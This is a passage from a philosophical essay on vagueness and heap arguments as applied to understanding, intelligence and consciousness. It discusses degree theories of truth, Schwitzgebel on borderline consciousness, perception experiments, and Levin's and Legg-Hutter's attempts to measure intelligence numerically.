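The logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave a rule for how true a statement of the form "if A, then B" is. If B is at least as true as A, the statement has a degree of truth of 1. If B is less true than A, the statement's degree is 1 minus the difference. In the girl's series, each statement is 0.001 less true than the one before, so each step has degree 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, which is close enough to 1 that we readily accept any one of them. But each step can lose 0.001, and over 1,000 steps these losses can add up to 1, so a chain of nearly true steps can lead from a wholly true premise to a wholly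 false conclusion.

The girl probably does not learn at an even rate. If all the change happened between systems 100 and 400, each of those 300 steps would lose about 0.0033 and the others would lose nothing, but the losses would still add up to 1.

Degrees of truth behave differently from probabilities. When two fair coins are tossed, the chance that both will land heads is 0.25. Now suppose that one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old. In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, the philosopher MacFarlane finds it reasonable to half-believe the combined claim that the first is shiny and the second is old, rather than believe it only to degree 0.25. Here we are not guessing at a hidden fact, as we are when we predict the toss.

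MacFarlane also defends the degree theory against the complaint that it gives up part of ordinary logic. A person with 50 million dollars is rich and a person with one dollar is not, so by ordinary logic some single dollar must make the difference. On the degree theory, deriving a contradiction from a statement shows that it is not wholly true, but not that it is wholly false. We can therefore use the Prime Mammal argument to show that "every mammal had a mother who was a mammal too" is less than wholly true without accepting that there was a first mammal.

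MacFarlane takes a harder objection from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe. It concerns two men of borderline height, but it applies equally to the girl. On the numbers above, "system 400 understands" has degree 0.4 and "system 500 understands" has degree 0.5, so "system 500 does not understand" also has degree 0.5. By the usual rule, two statements joined by "and" are together as true as the less true one. "System 400 understands and system 500 does not" therefore has degree 0.4, and so does "both understand". But the first statement is absurd, because the older girl knows everything relevant that the younger one did. Supervaluationists get this case right, because that statement is false wherever we put the cut-off.

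It is also unclear where the numbers come from. Nobody can say why a particular child's understanding should make a sentence true to degree 0.4 and not 0.41. Dennett's "sorta" avoids this problem by giving no number, but that leaves nothing to calculate with. The numbers are best seen as a model of how many tiny concessions can add up to a large one, and their exact values matter little for that purpose.

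### When there is more than one scale

A heap argument needs cases that can be ordered on a single scale. For "tall", that scale is height. For the girl we used age, but two children of the same age may understand different things about doctors. One may know that doctors prescribe medicine but think that anyone in a white coat is a doctor. The other may know that doctors need a licence but not what they do. To decide which child better understands what a doctor is, we have to decide which piece of knowledge matters more.

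In the 1960s, the philosopher William Alston distinguished uncertainty about how much of a feature a word requires from uncertainty about which combinations of features are enough for it to apply. His example of the second kind was "religion". Religions typically have gods, rituals, sacred objects and a moral code, but some forms of Buddhism have no creator god and some Christian groups have very little ritual. The way we use the word doesn't determine which features a religion can lack, or how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives a simpler example that involves no scale, which is whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man counts as decapitating him.

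"Intelligent" seems to be vague in both ways. Suppose researchers test three machines and score four abilities from 0 to 10.

| Ability | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Explaining its reasons | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Learning from one example | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Noticing its own mistakes | 4 | 8 | 3 |

If we add up the scores, B beats A 25 to 24. If planning and explaining count double, A wins 41 to 34. If learning and noticing mistakes count double instead, B wins 41 to 31. More testing would not help, because we already have all the scores. Unless there is some reason to prefer one set of weights, the question "which is more intelligent, A or B?" has no answer.

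Some comparisons still don't depend on taste. A and B both score higher than C on every ability, so they rank above it whatever positive weights we choose. The supervaluationist's idea applies here too, if we treat each acceptable set of weights as one way of sharpening "more intelligent". "A is more intelligent than C" is true under every such set, while "A is more intelligent than B" is true under only some.

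The example is also a problem for the view that truth comes in degrees. If "A is intelligent" and "B is intelligent" each have a numerical degree of truth, then either one is truer than the other or they are exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to A should put it ahead, but raising A's planning score from 9 to 9.1 would not clearly make A more intelligent than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that when two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, we may be unable to say that either is redder.

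### Splitting a cluster into its parts

Aaron Sloman held that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities, but he thinks "understanding" is a vague word. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) calls it a cluster concept, a word for a loose collection of abilities with no fixed rule about which ones are necessary or sufficient. His example is people who have lost some of their language abilities after brain damage. Everyone would agree that a patient who has lost all of these abilities does not understand language, and that a patient who has kept them all does. For many patients in between, he thinks arguing about the word may be as silly as arguing about whether a circle is an ellipse, a classification that is useful to mathematicians but not to wheel-makers.

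Sloman proposes to replace such words with several more exact ones, based on the mechanisms that produce the abilities. He works this out for emotions:

- Some kinds of fear need only mechanisms that react automatically to what is happening.
- Apprehension also needs a mechanism for considering what might happen.
- Humiliation needs a further mechanism that monitors and evaluates the creature's own thinking.

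Asking whether insects have emotions then becomes asking which of these mechanisms they have. That may be hard to answer, but it is clear what would count as evidence. Similarly, we can ask whether a patient follows spoken instructions, names objects or notices when she has misheard. The answers guide treatment better than a general judgement about whether she understands. Sloman distinguishes a patient who knows what is happening around him but cannot care about it from one who cares but cannot know.

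Sloman acknowledges that some of the component abilities may themselves be clusters, so splitting reduces vagueness without necessarily removing it. A court deciding whether a patient understood the will she signed would also still have to answer yes or no, even with a list of her abilities to inform the decision.

Sloman also argues that the differences between minds do not form a continuum, because genes change in discrete steps and a working program cannot contain half an instruction. But discrete steps do not rule out vagueness, since wheat comes in whole grains and "heap" is still vague. His argument is stronger where a single step has a large effect, as when removing one instruction stops a program from working, whereas removing one grain hardly changes a heap.

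### Two inferences that fail

The lack of a sharp line between humans and other animals suggests that a series of small steps connects them. Many people conclude that the difference is "only one of degree". This can mean just that small steps connect the two, but it usually suggests that one creature has more of the same thing that the other has less of, which doesn't follow. Small steps connect the fertilised egg to the woman of eighteen, but the egg does not have a very small amount of her knowledge about doctors. Along the way she acquired memory, language and the idea of a profession, none of which the egg had at all.

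The biologist Richard Dawkins makes a similar point about ancestry in the New Statesman. Your ancestor about 200 million generations ago was a fish, yet at every step in between, parent and child belonged to the same species. Dawkins concludes that there never was a first *Homo sapiens*, but he insists that humans differ from other species in important ways. Dennett (2018) is also a gradualist who writes of "landmark differences" between kinds of mind, and the heap paradox doesn't rule out holding both views.

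The opposite inference, from an obvious difference to a sharp line, is invalid. Noon differs plainly from midnight, yet no moment of dusk separates day from night. Likewise, a person plainly understands and a thermostat plainly does not, but it doesn't follow that understanding must switch on at some point. Dawkins gives the example of the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, which live side by side in western Europe and do not interbreed. On his account, populations around the Arctic link the two, and each interbreeds with its neighbours, so there are two clearly different birds with no line between them anywhere on the ring. Genetic studies suggest that these gulls' real history is messier, but such a ring is certainly possible.

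Epistemicists think every vague word has a sharp cut-off, so they would accept that "understanding" has one. But they would say the same of "heap", so the cut-off is not evidence that understanding involves anything special. Anyone who thinks the boundary is significant needs a separate argument, for example that understanding depends on a mechanism that a system must either have or lack and that makes a large difference when it appears.

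### Lines drawn for a purpose

When a decision requires a yes or a no, people can draw a line where none exists, as the law does with adulthood. The girl turns eighteen between systems 977 and 978, so in many countries she can vote as system 978 but not as system 977. Dawkins observes that some fifteen-year-olds are better qualified to vote than some forty-year-olds, but that most of us would recoil from a test for voters. Age is a poor measure of competence, but it is easy to check, and officials can't use it to exclude people they dislike.

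A stipulated line can still be badly placed. A voting age of four or fifty would misclassify clear cases. Within the borderline region, the best place for the line depends on which mistakes are worse. A hospital might accept a machine that explains drug interactions correctly 95 per cent of the time if a pharmacist checks every answer, but demand far higher accuracy if nobody does. Both thresholds could be reasonable because they serve different purposes.

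Drawing a line also discards information. British universities sort students into a few degree classes, and Dawkins points out that the weakest student in one class is usually much closer to the strongest in the class below than to the strongest in her own. An employer who sees only the class will overestimate the gap between those two students. It therefore helps to publish the score along with the verdict.

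Scientists draw lines of this kind too. Hair and milk are good signs that an animal is a mammal, but according to the journal Inference (2016), an animal is a mammal because it descends from the most recent common ancestor of all mammals. To avoid circularity, biologists can name some living groups, such as platypuses and humans, and look for their latest common ancestor. This gives "mammal" a far more definite starting point, but that ancestor need not have differed noticeably from its own parents. If platypuses and their egg-laying relatives had died out before anyone classified them, biologists might have chosen a later ancestor, even though the earlier animals would have been the same.

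In the same way, the hospital's threshold determines which machines it will use, but a machine that scores just above the threshold may understand no more about drugs than one that scores just below.

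## Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many people who accept that "heap" and "understands" have borderline cases deny that "conscious" does, in the sense of there being something it is like to be a creature. On their view, a snail either feels something, however dimly, and is conscious, or feels nothing and isn't. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares this to a light, which is on however faintly it glows.

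We also expect research to tell us more about whether a creature is conscious than about whether someone is bald. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, observes that when we wonder whether octopuses have experiences, we assume there is a fact of the matter and science might find it.

Wakefulness comes in degrees. A patient may be only just awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that being partly awake definitely feels like something. If we try to picture the moment between dreamless sleep and a dream, we picture either nothing or a faint dream. Schwitzgebel, who now defends borderline consciousness, described the same difficulty in a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*. He could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, neither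 clearly in nor clearly out, but not a creature halfway between having experiences and having none.

### Degrees are not borderline cases

A bee could be much less conscious than a dog and still be definitely conscious, just as a dimmed lamp is still on. The philosopher Andrew Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the best-known objections to such degrees fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, but that most theories imply it does. *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* compares the word to adjectives with a minimal standard, such as "bent". One rod can be more bent than another, but any bend at all makes a rod bent. Simon agrees that consciousness can vary in intensity but denies that it has borderline cases.

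A property can have borderline cases even if all its clear cases have it to the same degree. A lorry and a bicycle are equally vehicles, but Schwitzgebel suggests that a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline vehicle.

An indistinct experience isn't a borderline case of consciousness either. A sensation may be somewhere between a pain and a tickle, but whoever has it is definitely feeling something. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee distinguishes two things we might mean when we say that the lights are on inside. Consciousness could be the light, which makes a creature feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. If what a creature feels is indistinct, that doesn't show that the creature is a borderline case of feeling anything at all.

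### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by elimination. He lists four possibilities, one of which must be true:

1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things are conscious, others are not, and there are borderline cases in between.

The first two are hard to believe, and he thinks they only postpone the choice between the others. Even if someone denies that consciousness exists because the word suggests an immaterial self, people in pain still differ from stones in some psychological way, and we can ask whether that difference has a sharp boundary. If every electron is conscious, we can ask which combinations of electrons are conscious too. Ten particles form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most people who think everything is conscious would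 not want to count each combination as another mind, especially if its particles are in different galaxies. They then need a boundary between the combinations that are conscious and those that are not, and it must be either sharp or vague.

On most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information, how flexibly an animal learns or how well it represents its own states. None of these theories gives a reason to expect that one more connection between neurons would make an unconscious creature conscious. A defender of a sharp line could reply that consciousness arrives in a large jump, as ice does when water freezes. But many properties of water change together when it freezes, and Schwitzgebel finds no such change at the start of consciousness. Waking up changes a great deal at once, but we are already conscious when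 we dream. The abilities of living animals form something close to a continuum, and nobody has found a moment in a fetus's development when so much changes at once. The defender could instead say that consciousness begins while almost nothing else changes, but then it would have hardly any effect on what a creature does, and the usual evidence could not detect it.

Alternatively, the jump to consciousness could be tiny. We can imagine a visual field shrinking to a grey dot, which then disappears. This avoids a dramatic change, but it is hard to say which animal has only the dot. A lizard sees in some detail, so if it is conscious at all, its experience is presumably richer than that. The same goes for ants and snails. The search for the minimum leads to ever simpler systems, and similar reasoning led the philosopher David Chalmers to consider whether a thermostat might be conscious.

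This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks consciousness is a complex process in the brain, but it has little force against someone who rejects that assumption. Epistemicists, who think every vague word has a hidden cut-off, would have to restate Schwitzgebel's conclusion as the claim that "conscious" works like "green", whose exact cut-off nobody cares much about.

### Imagining a case in between

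Schwitzgebel thinks it is illegitimate to demand that we imagine a borderline experience from the inside. To meet the demand, we would have to imagine what the state is definitely like, but a state that is definitely like something is not borderline. He compares the demand to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald men. A pupil makes a similar mistake if she rejects the imaginary number 3i because she can't picture 3i sheep.

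The review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a mental state from the inside, by putting ourselves into something like it, and from the outside, as when we picture someone else's brain. If the state is borderline, imagining it from the inside will at best be a borderline success. From the outside, we can easily imagine a brain that shares information to an intermediate extent. The reviewer suspects that we refuse to call this a borderline case of consciousness because we still half-believe in a separate mental substance. Similarly, many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force. Biologists now accept viruses as borderline cases.

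These replies explain why our failure to imagine a borderline case is weak evidence that there are none. They don't supply an example, and Schwitzgebel admits he can only point to clear cases on each side and argue that something must lie between them. With the right theory, he could do more. Suppose the theory implied that a brain sharing information among X processes is definitely conscious, that one sharing it among X − 1,000 definitely isn't, and that there is no sudden jump between the two. Researchers could then study a brain at X − 360 and get used to the idea of borderline consciousness.

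### The case for a sharp line

Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and is right to be, then common versions of functionalism are false, as are common versions of the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states. Suppose, for example, that being conscious were the same thing as having neurons that fire in rhythm roughly 40 times a second. "Roughly 40" has borderline cases, so consciousness would have them too. Schwitzgebel can accept Antony's conditional, but he is more confident that consciousness depends on some graded process than that it is sharp, so he concludes that it has borderline cases.

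Antony argues in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* that our concept of consciousness is sharp. To conceive of borderline baldness, we imagine a row of men with less and less hair. He thinks we can't imagine a similar series for consciousness. A point of view can't develop gradually before consciousness does, because having one implies being conscious. The number of active neurons can vary gradually, but we can't tell from our concept of consciousness whether neurons matter. Schwitzgebel replies that our concept may be incomplete. People in 1500 might have thought that there were borderline cases between lead and gold but none between living and nonliving things, and the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. Antony himself allows that our concept of consciousness might change as we learn more.

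Simon's argument relies on zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to us that have no experiences:

1. Every borderline case of a word has a description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. "He is five foot ten" does this for "tall" in a room of European men. Simply calling him borderline tall doesn't count.
2. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction, so nobody could deduce from physical facts alone that a creature has experiences.
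3. A physical description therefore can't show that a creature is borderline conscious, since for all it tells us the creature could be a zombie, which is definitely not conscious.
4. Descriptions of experience do no better. Drifting off to sleep, for example, is compatible with an exact cut-off that we fail to notice.
5. So no description meets the requirement, and "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

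The argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, which many physicalists accept, not that they be possible. Its first step is easier to doubt, because someone who used the word "alive" competently in 1750 would not have recognised a virus as a borderline case, however well we described it. Simon allows that "conscious" may likewise have features we don't yet understand, and that a future vocabulary for the inner nature of matter might let us describe borderline cases.

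Michael Tye once thought that consciousness was vague. His example was a tone that fades until the listener can't tell whether she still hears it. In his 2021 book, he rejects this example because a person can hear silence and so is having an experience throughout. He now thinks that only what we experience can be borderline, and he proposes a simple, all-or-nothing property called consciousness*, which even quarks have. On his view, quarks are not conscious because they don't represent anything. We are conscious because our particles pass consciousness* on to inner states that represent the world and are ready to guide action. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye argues that any physical property of a complex thing would have borderline cases, so one without them must belong to the most basic things.

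The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a state can be borderline ready to guide action. If consciousness* passes to some such states and not to others, the cut-off seems as arbitrary as those Tye wanted to avoid. P. D. Magnus, another commenter on the blog post, imagines replacing a person's electrons one by one with electrons that lack consciousness*. One or two replacements would surely not end her consciousness, but it is unclear whether replacing a thousand would, or replacing all of them. Tye could answer that a single particle with the property is enough, though Schwitzgebel finds replies of this kind ad hoc. An intuition about what we can imagine is a weak reason to posit a new property of all matter.

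### Whether awareness arrives all at once

Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether people become aware of a particular sight suddenly or gradually. Much of this work concerns global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain handle most information separately, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version, the broadcast begins with an "ignition", in which activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) point out in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* that this predicts a sudden change, whereas other models predict a gradual one.

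Average ratings can't show whether awareness comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing. If people rate how visible a word was from 0 to 20, an average of 10 may mean that they saw it half clearly every time, or that they saw it perfectly half the time and not at all the rest. Researchers therefore have to look at the individual ratings.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used the attentional blink to test whether conscious perception comes in degrees. When two targets appear in a rapid series of images, people often miss the second if it follows the first within about half a second. Participants rated the visibility of the second target, a number word, on a 21-point scale. They used the scale in an all-or-none way, either identifying the word as well as they did outside the blink or not detecting it at all.

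*Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, 2006) challenged this conclusion by comparing methods of report. Overgaard and Thomas Ramsøy had earlier used participants' own descriptions to develop a scale with four labelled steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. People who use it often report the two middle steps, so the jump that Sergent and Dehaene found may partly reflect the 21-position scale they used. With that many positions to choose from, people may simply sort words into seen and unseen. But labels can influence answers too, since a person who reads "brief glimpse" may be readier to report one.

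Researchers can also test this by asking people to reproduce what they saw, for instance by picking a colour from a continuous range. If awareness failed completely on some trials, the answers should be a mixture of fairly accurate choices and pure guesses. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reports results from 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink and masking, in which a second image quickly follows the first. A model with a single scale of signal strength easily accounted for all four sets of data without a separate category for complete failures, although this doesn't prove that such failures never happen.

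Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, argue that both the graded and the all-or-none views may be right. On their account, awareness of simple features such as colour tends to grow gradually, while awareness of meaning, such as what a number word means, tends to arrive suddenly. This would explain some of the disagreement, because the experiments used different kinds of target.

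Neither result would settle whether consciousness has borderline cases. Everyone in these experiments was awake and definitely conscious, and the experiments tested only what they were conscious of. Even if a sight usually enters awareness suddenly, there could be rare cases in between, and Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical. If it enters gradually, a defender of a sharp boundary can say that the briefest glimpse is already an experience.

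### Workspaces in machines

Even if ignition is always all-or-none in people, this may only be a feature of human brains. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that an artificial system could make information available to some of its processes and not to others. Suppose a robot has ten processes that could use a signal from its camera. Under global workspace theory, the signal is conscious if it reaches all ten and not if it reaches only one. A signal that reaches five might be a borderline case. Schwitzgebel suggests that such cases are rare in humans but could be common in systems with a different design. By contrast, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how unified a system is, requires a sharp boundary.

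In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like representations in language models. The finding bears on consciousness only if global workspace theory is true, and many researchers reject that theory. Even then, we would also need to know how many of a model's processes can use the information in these representations, and whether it becomes available to them suddenly or gradually. If the answers fell between those for a waking person and those for a system with no workspace, Schwitzgebel's argument would make the model a candidate for borderline consciousness, though this would not show that the model feels anything.

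### If understanding requires consciousness

If understanding requires consciousness, its boundary is as sharp or as blurred as that of consciousness, at least among systems that already have the necessary abilities. Suppose every robot in a row can explain as well as Carla why the draught makes a tunnel safe. Each differs slightly from the next, but only in whatever consciousness depends on, and the first is definitely not conscious while the last definitely is. Since their abilities are the same, only consciousness could determine which of them understand. If consciousness has a sharp boundary, one robot understands the tunnels and its nearly identical neighbour does not. If consciousness has borderline cases, some of the robots are borderline cases of understanding.

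A sharp boundary for consciousness doesn't imply one for understanding when the abilities are still developing. The girl who is learning about doctors was conscious long before she understood what a doctor is. Even if her consciousness began at an exact moment, her understanding could have grown gradually, with no first week in which she had it.

The requirement of consciousness also needs careful wording, because a mathematician still understands algebra in dreamless sleep. Searle's version allows for this, since he holds that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become so. Schwitzgebel counts Searle among those who reject borderline consciousness, which fits Searle's view that a computer's understanding is exactly zero, however much it can do. The philosopher Galen Strawson also ties understanding to experience, since he thinks there is something it is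 like to understand a sentence as we hear it.

Dennett denies that understanding requires consciousness, because he thinks comprehension consists of competences. He also accepts that consciousness can have borderline cases. People who are functionalists about belief but not about sensations can also deny that understanding requires consciousness. On their view, even if consciousness had a sharp boundary, a hospital could not use it to determine whether a machine understands drug interactions.

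## Measuring intelligence on one scale, from cells upward

The hospital might do better with a number that researchers could measure in any system without first settling what that system feels. The most ambitious such proposal, which grew out of a dispute about how biologists should talk, puts cells, animals, people and machines on a single scale.

Biologists usually say that genes aren't really selfish and that cells don't really work out where they are, even when it helps to think of them that way. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, argue that this caution has gone too far and steers biologists away from promising hypotheses. They want biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, that is, as things that have goals and use information to reach them. But they say cells' abilities are limited and, according to the summary *Time to treat cells as agents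 with agendas* (2020), liken cells to idiot savants. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they say the scale of an agent's goals is what matters. A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, while tissues, brains and ant colonies can pursue larger ones.

### Tissues that reach a goal

Levin's main evidence comes from growing bodies. When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new places. In *Cognition all the way down*, an interview with Challenger (2023), Levin describes how his group scrambled these organs, so that the eyes sat off to the side and the nostrils on the back of the head. The organs moved along paths they never normally take, and the tadpoles still became largely normal frogs, so the genes can't simply specify a fixed set of movements.

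Flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece. Levin's group found a pattern of voltages across the cells that marks how many heads the animal should have, and changed it with drugs, without editing any genes. The worm kept its single head, but when the researchers cut off the head and tail, the middle piece grew a head at each end. Its descendants did the same in later rounds of cutting.

Dennett says in the same interview that many simple mechanisms, unlike stones, can make mistakes, which is a sign that they use information. The two-headed worm seems to be such a mistake.

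Reaching the same end from many starting points is weaker evidence of a goal than it sounds, since a marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever we release it. The flatworm experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed a stored pattern while leaving the body as it was, and the pattern later determined what the tissue built. A thermostat's setting works in much the same way, so the experiment is good evidence that the tissue has something like a setting, but not that it understands what a head is.

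### The best way to interact with a system

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, turns this approach into a general test. To find out how much of a mind something has, we should try different ways of changing its behaviour and see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. He arranges systems by what works on them:

- To change what a mechanical clock does, we have to alter its parts.
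- With a thermostat, we can change the setting without knowing how the heating works.
- We can train an animal with rewards without knowing how its brain stores what it learns.
- A good argument can change what a person does.

Researchers have trained pigeons to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Achieving this by controlling individual neurons is not currently feasible, so the pigeon belongs with the systems that learn. Supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold does not help anyone make a better flask. Levin presents the test as a version of Dennett's intentional stance that engineers can apply.

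Levin goes further in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), where he calls "life vs. machine" a brittle distinction that was good enough only before developmental biology, evolutionary theory and cybernetics. His main argument is that engineers can now combine living cells and electronics in almost any proportion. One machine might be 95 per cent human brain and 5 per cent robot, and another the reverse. No percentage seems to be the point at which real cognition begins.

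This is a heap argument, and it has the usual weakness that small steps can lead to a large change. Percentages are also a poor scale, because a hybrid's abilities depend on how its parts connect, and two machines with the same share of living cells could differ enormously. The argument does count against anyone who thinks living material makes the difference, because they have to say how much of it is enough.

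The test's result depends on the purpose. An anaesthetist who needs a patient to lie still during surgery uses a drug, because no argument would work. That doesn't put the patient at the same point on the scale as a clock. Levin would agree, since he thinks that words such as "machine" and "learning agent" describe ways of dealing with a system, and that several can fit the same one. But then the test shows which methods work on a system, and those methods may differ sharply, because some systems respond to arguments and others don't, whatever we call them.

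### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to replace such judgements with a calculation. They start from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described solving a problem as a search through possible states. Their version of a problem space has five parts, which a lock with three numbered wheels can illustrate:

1. The states are the situations the system can be in, including those that count as success. The lock has 1,000 settings, from 000 to 999, and one of them opens it.
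2. The operators are the available moves, each with a cost in time or energy. Here a move is trying a setting, and each try costs the same.
3. The constraints rule out impossible moves, such as stopping a wheel halfway between two numbers.
4. The evaluation says how good each state is. The lock is either open or shut.
5. The horizon is how many moves ahead the system can take into account.

Intelligence in a given problem space is then the system's search efficiency:

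K = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search ÷ average cost of the system's own search)

Blind search means choosing at random among the permitted moves. A child who tries random settings is searching blindly and needs 1,000 tries on average, so the child's K is 0. A burglar who can feel when each wheel is in the right position needs 5.5 tries per wheel on average, or 16.5 altogether, so his K is about 1.8. The owner knows the number and needs one try, so her K is 3. Each extra point means the search takes a tenth as many tries, and a system that did worse than chance would score below zero.

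A limitation of K is that it doesn't distinguish finding an answer from already having it, so the owner in the example scores highest although she solved nothing today.

### An amoeba and a flatworm

The slime-mould amoeba *Dictyostelium* crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a 100-micrometre journey, about ten times the length of the cell. They estimate from measurements of how amoebas wander that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, and they take the directed journey to last about 100 seconds. The ratio is between 150 and 200, which makes K about 2.2 or 2.3.

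They note that another standard formula for random walks would halve the first estimate and bring K down to about 1.9 or 2. The figure is rough for other reasons too. On an endless surface, a random walk takes infinite time on average to reach a particular spot, so any finite estimate assumes that something keeps the amoeba in the area. A journey of 100 micrometres in 100 seconds also seems too fast, since these cells more often crawl at around 10 micrometres a minute. At that speed the journey would take 600 seconds and K would be about 1.5. The amoeba still does much better than chance, but "two-hundred-fold" is one of several defensible figures.

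The flatworm's result is far more dramatic. When researchers put worms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks channels that cells use to control their voltage, most of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences were more or less active in the new heads than in ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin reason as follows:

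1. Suppose the worm had to find the right combination of just ten genes among these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations.
2. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tried one new combination every 30 hours, covering all the combinations would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe.
3. The worm took 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
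4. The ratio is roughly 10²¹, so K is about 21.

They call this estimate very conservative, because the real search might involve far more than ten genes. But the estimate assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, blind search would be a million times faster and K would fall to 15.

A larger problem is that the calculation ignores partial success. In the five-junction example, keeping the turns that worked reduced the average number of deaths from 1,023 to 15. Suppose each of the ten gene changes helped a little by itself, and the cells kept and shared any change that helped. With 100,000 cells, the tissue could try all 2,700 genes in one 30-hour cycle. Even if it had to find the ten changes one at a time, it would need only ten cycles, or 12.5 days, a third of the time the real worm took. So 10²¹ measures the worm's advantage over the worst reasonable method, and simple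 trial and error might have much the same advantage over that method.

The worm may not have searched for a solution at all. Flatworms never meet barium in nature, so they can't have evolved a response to barium itself. But Levin suggested in 2022 that their cells might treat it as one of a wider class of stresses that overexcite cells, and use a response that had already evolved for those stresses.

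Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and see it as a virtue that researchers must state their assumptions to use the formula. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify comparing the worm's 21 with the amoeba's 2, because the two figures come from different problem spaces. For example, a person who correctly entered a 22-digit code from memory would score 22, one more than the worm.

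### A marble in a bowl

The marble in the bowl is a useful test of whether K measures intelligence. Suppose we coat the bowl with honey so that the marble doesn't overshoot, and divide the line from the rim to the bottom into 100 steps. The marble takes all 100 in order. A random walk that starts at the rim and can't leave the bowl needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps on average. The marble's K is therefore 2, about the same as the amoeba's. If we divide the same line into 1,000 steps, the marble's K rises to 3.

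| System | Blind search | Actual search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | 15,000–20,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.2–2.3 |
| Flatworm | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds | 21 |
| Marble, 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 100 steps | 2 |
| Marble, 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 3 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin can give a good reply. They require the random walk to obey the same constraints as the real system, and a marble at rest can't roll uphill. If we rule out uphill moves, the random walk also goes straight to the bottom and the marble's K is 0. An amoeba can crawl in any direction, and it wanders when there is no signal to follow. It also moves using its own energy, while gravity pulls the marble.

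This lets the amoeba qualify, but only because we decided to count gravity as a constraint and the amoeba's chemistry as its method of search. In a detailed enough description, chemistry fixes each of the amoeba's movements too, and the formula doesn't specify how detailed the description should be. A toy car with a battery and a light sensor would qualify anyway, since it can drive in any direction, uses its own energy and reaches a lamp much faster than a random walk would.

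A second reply draws on William James, who defined intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. If we put a ridge in the bowl, the marble stops behind it. A clever dog that sees food on the other side of a fence will go around, even though this first takes it further from the food. Levin treats this ability to move away from a goal to reach it as a mark of greater intelligence. It is a better test than the plain comparison with chance, but the amoeba's score of about 2 does not measure this ability because its journey had no obstacles.

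### Two other ways to make intelligence a quantity

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to capture how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, so they added up its performance in every environment that a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. C(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. (Legg and Hutter call this K, but it is unrelated to the K used for search efficiency.) Simpler environments count for more, so one that needs a 10-bit program has 32 times the weight of one that needs a 15-bit program.

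This avoids the problem of choosing a single task, but nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can drastically change how agents rank. A device that always does the same thing scores above zero, since some environments reward that action. To apply the measure to an amoeba, we would also have to decide which of its movements correspond to actions in each environment, such as moves in a game of chess.

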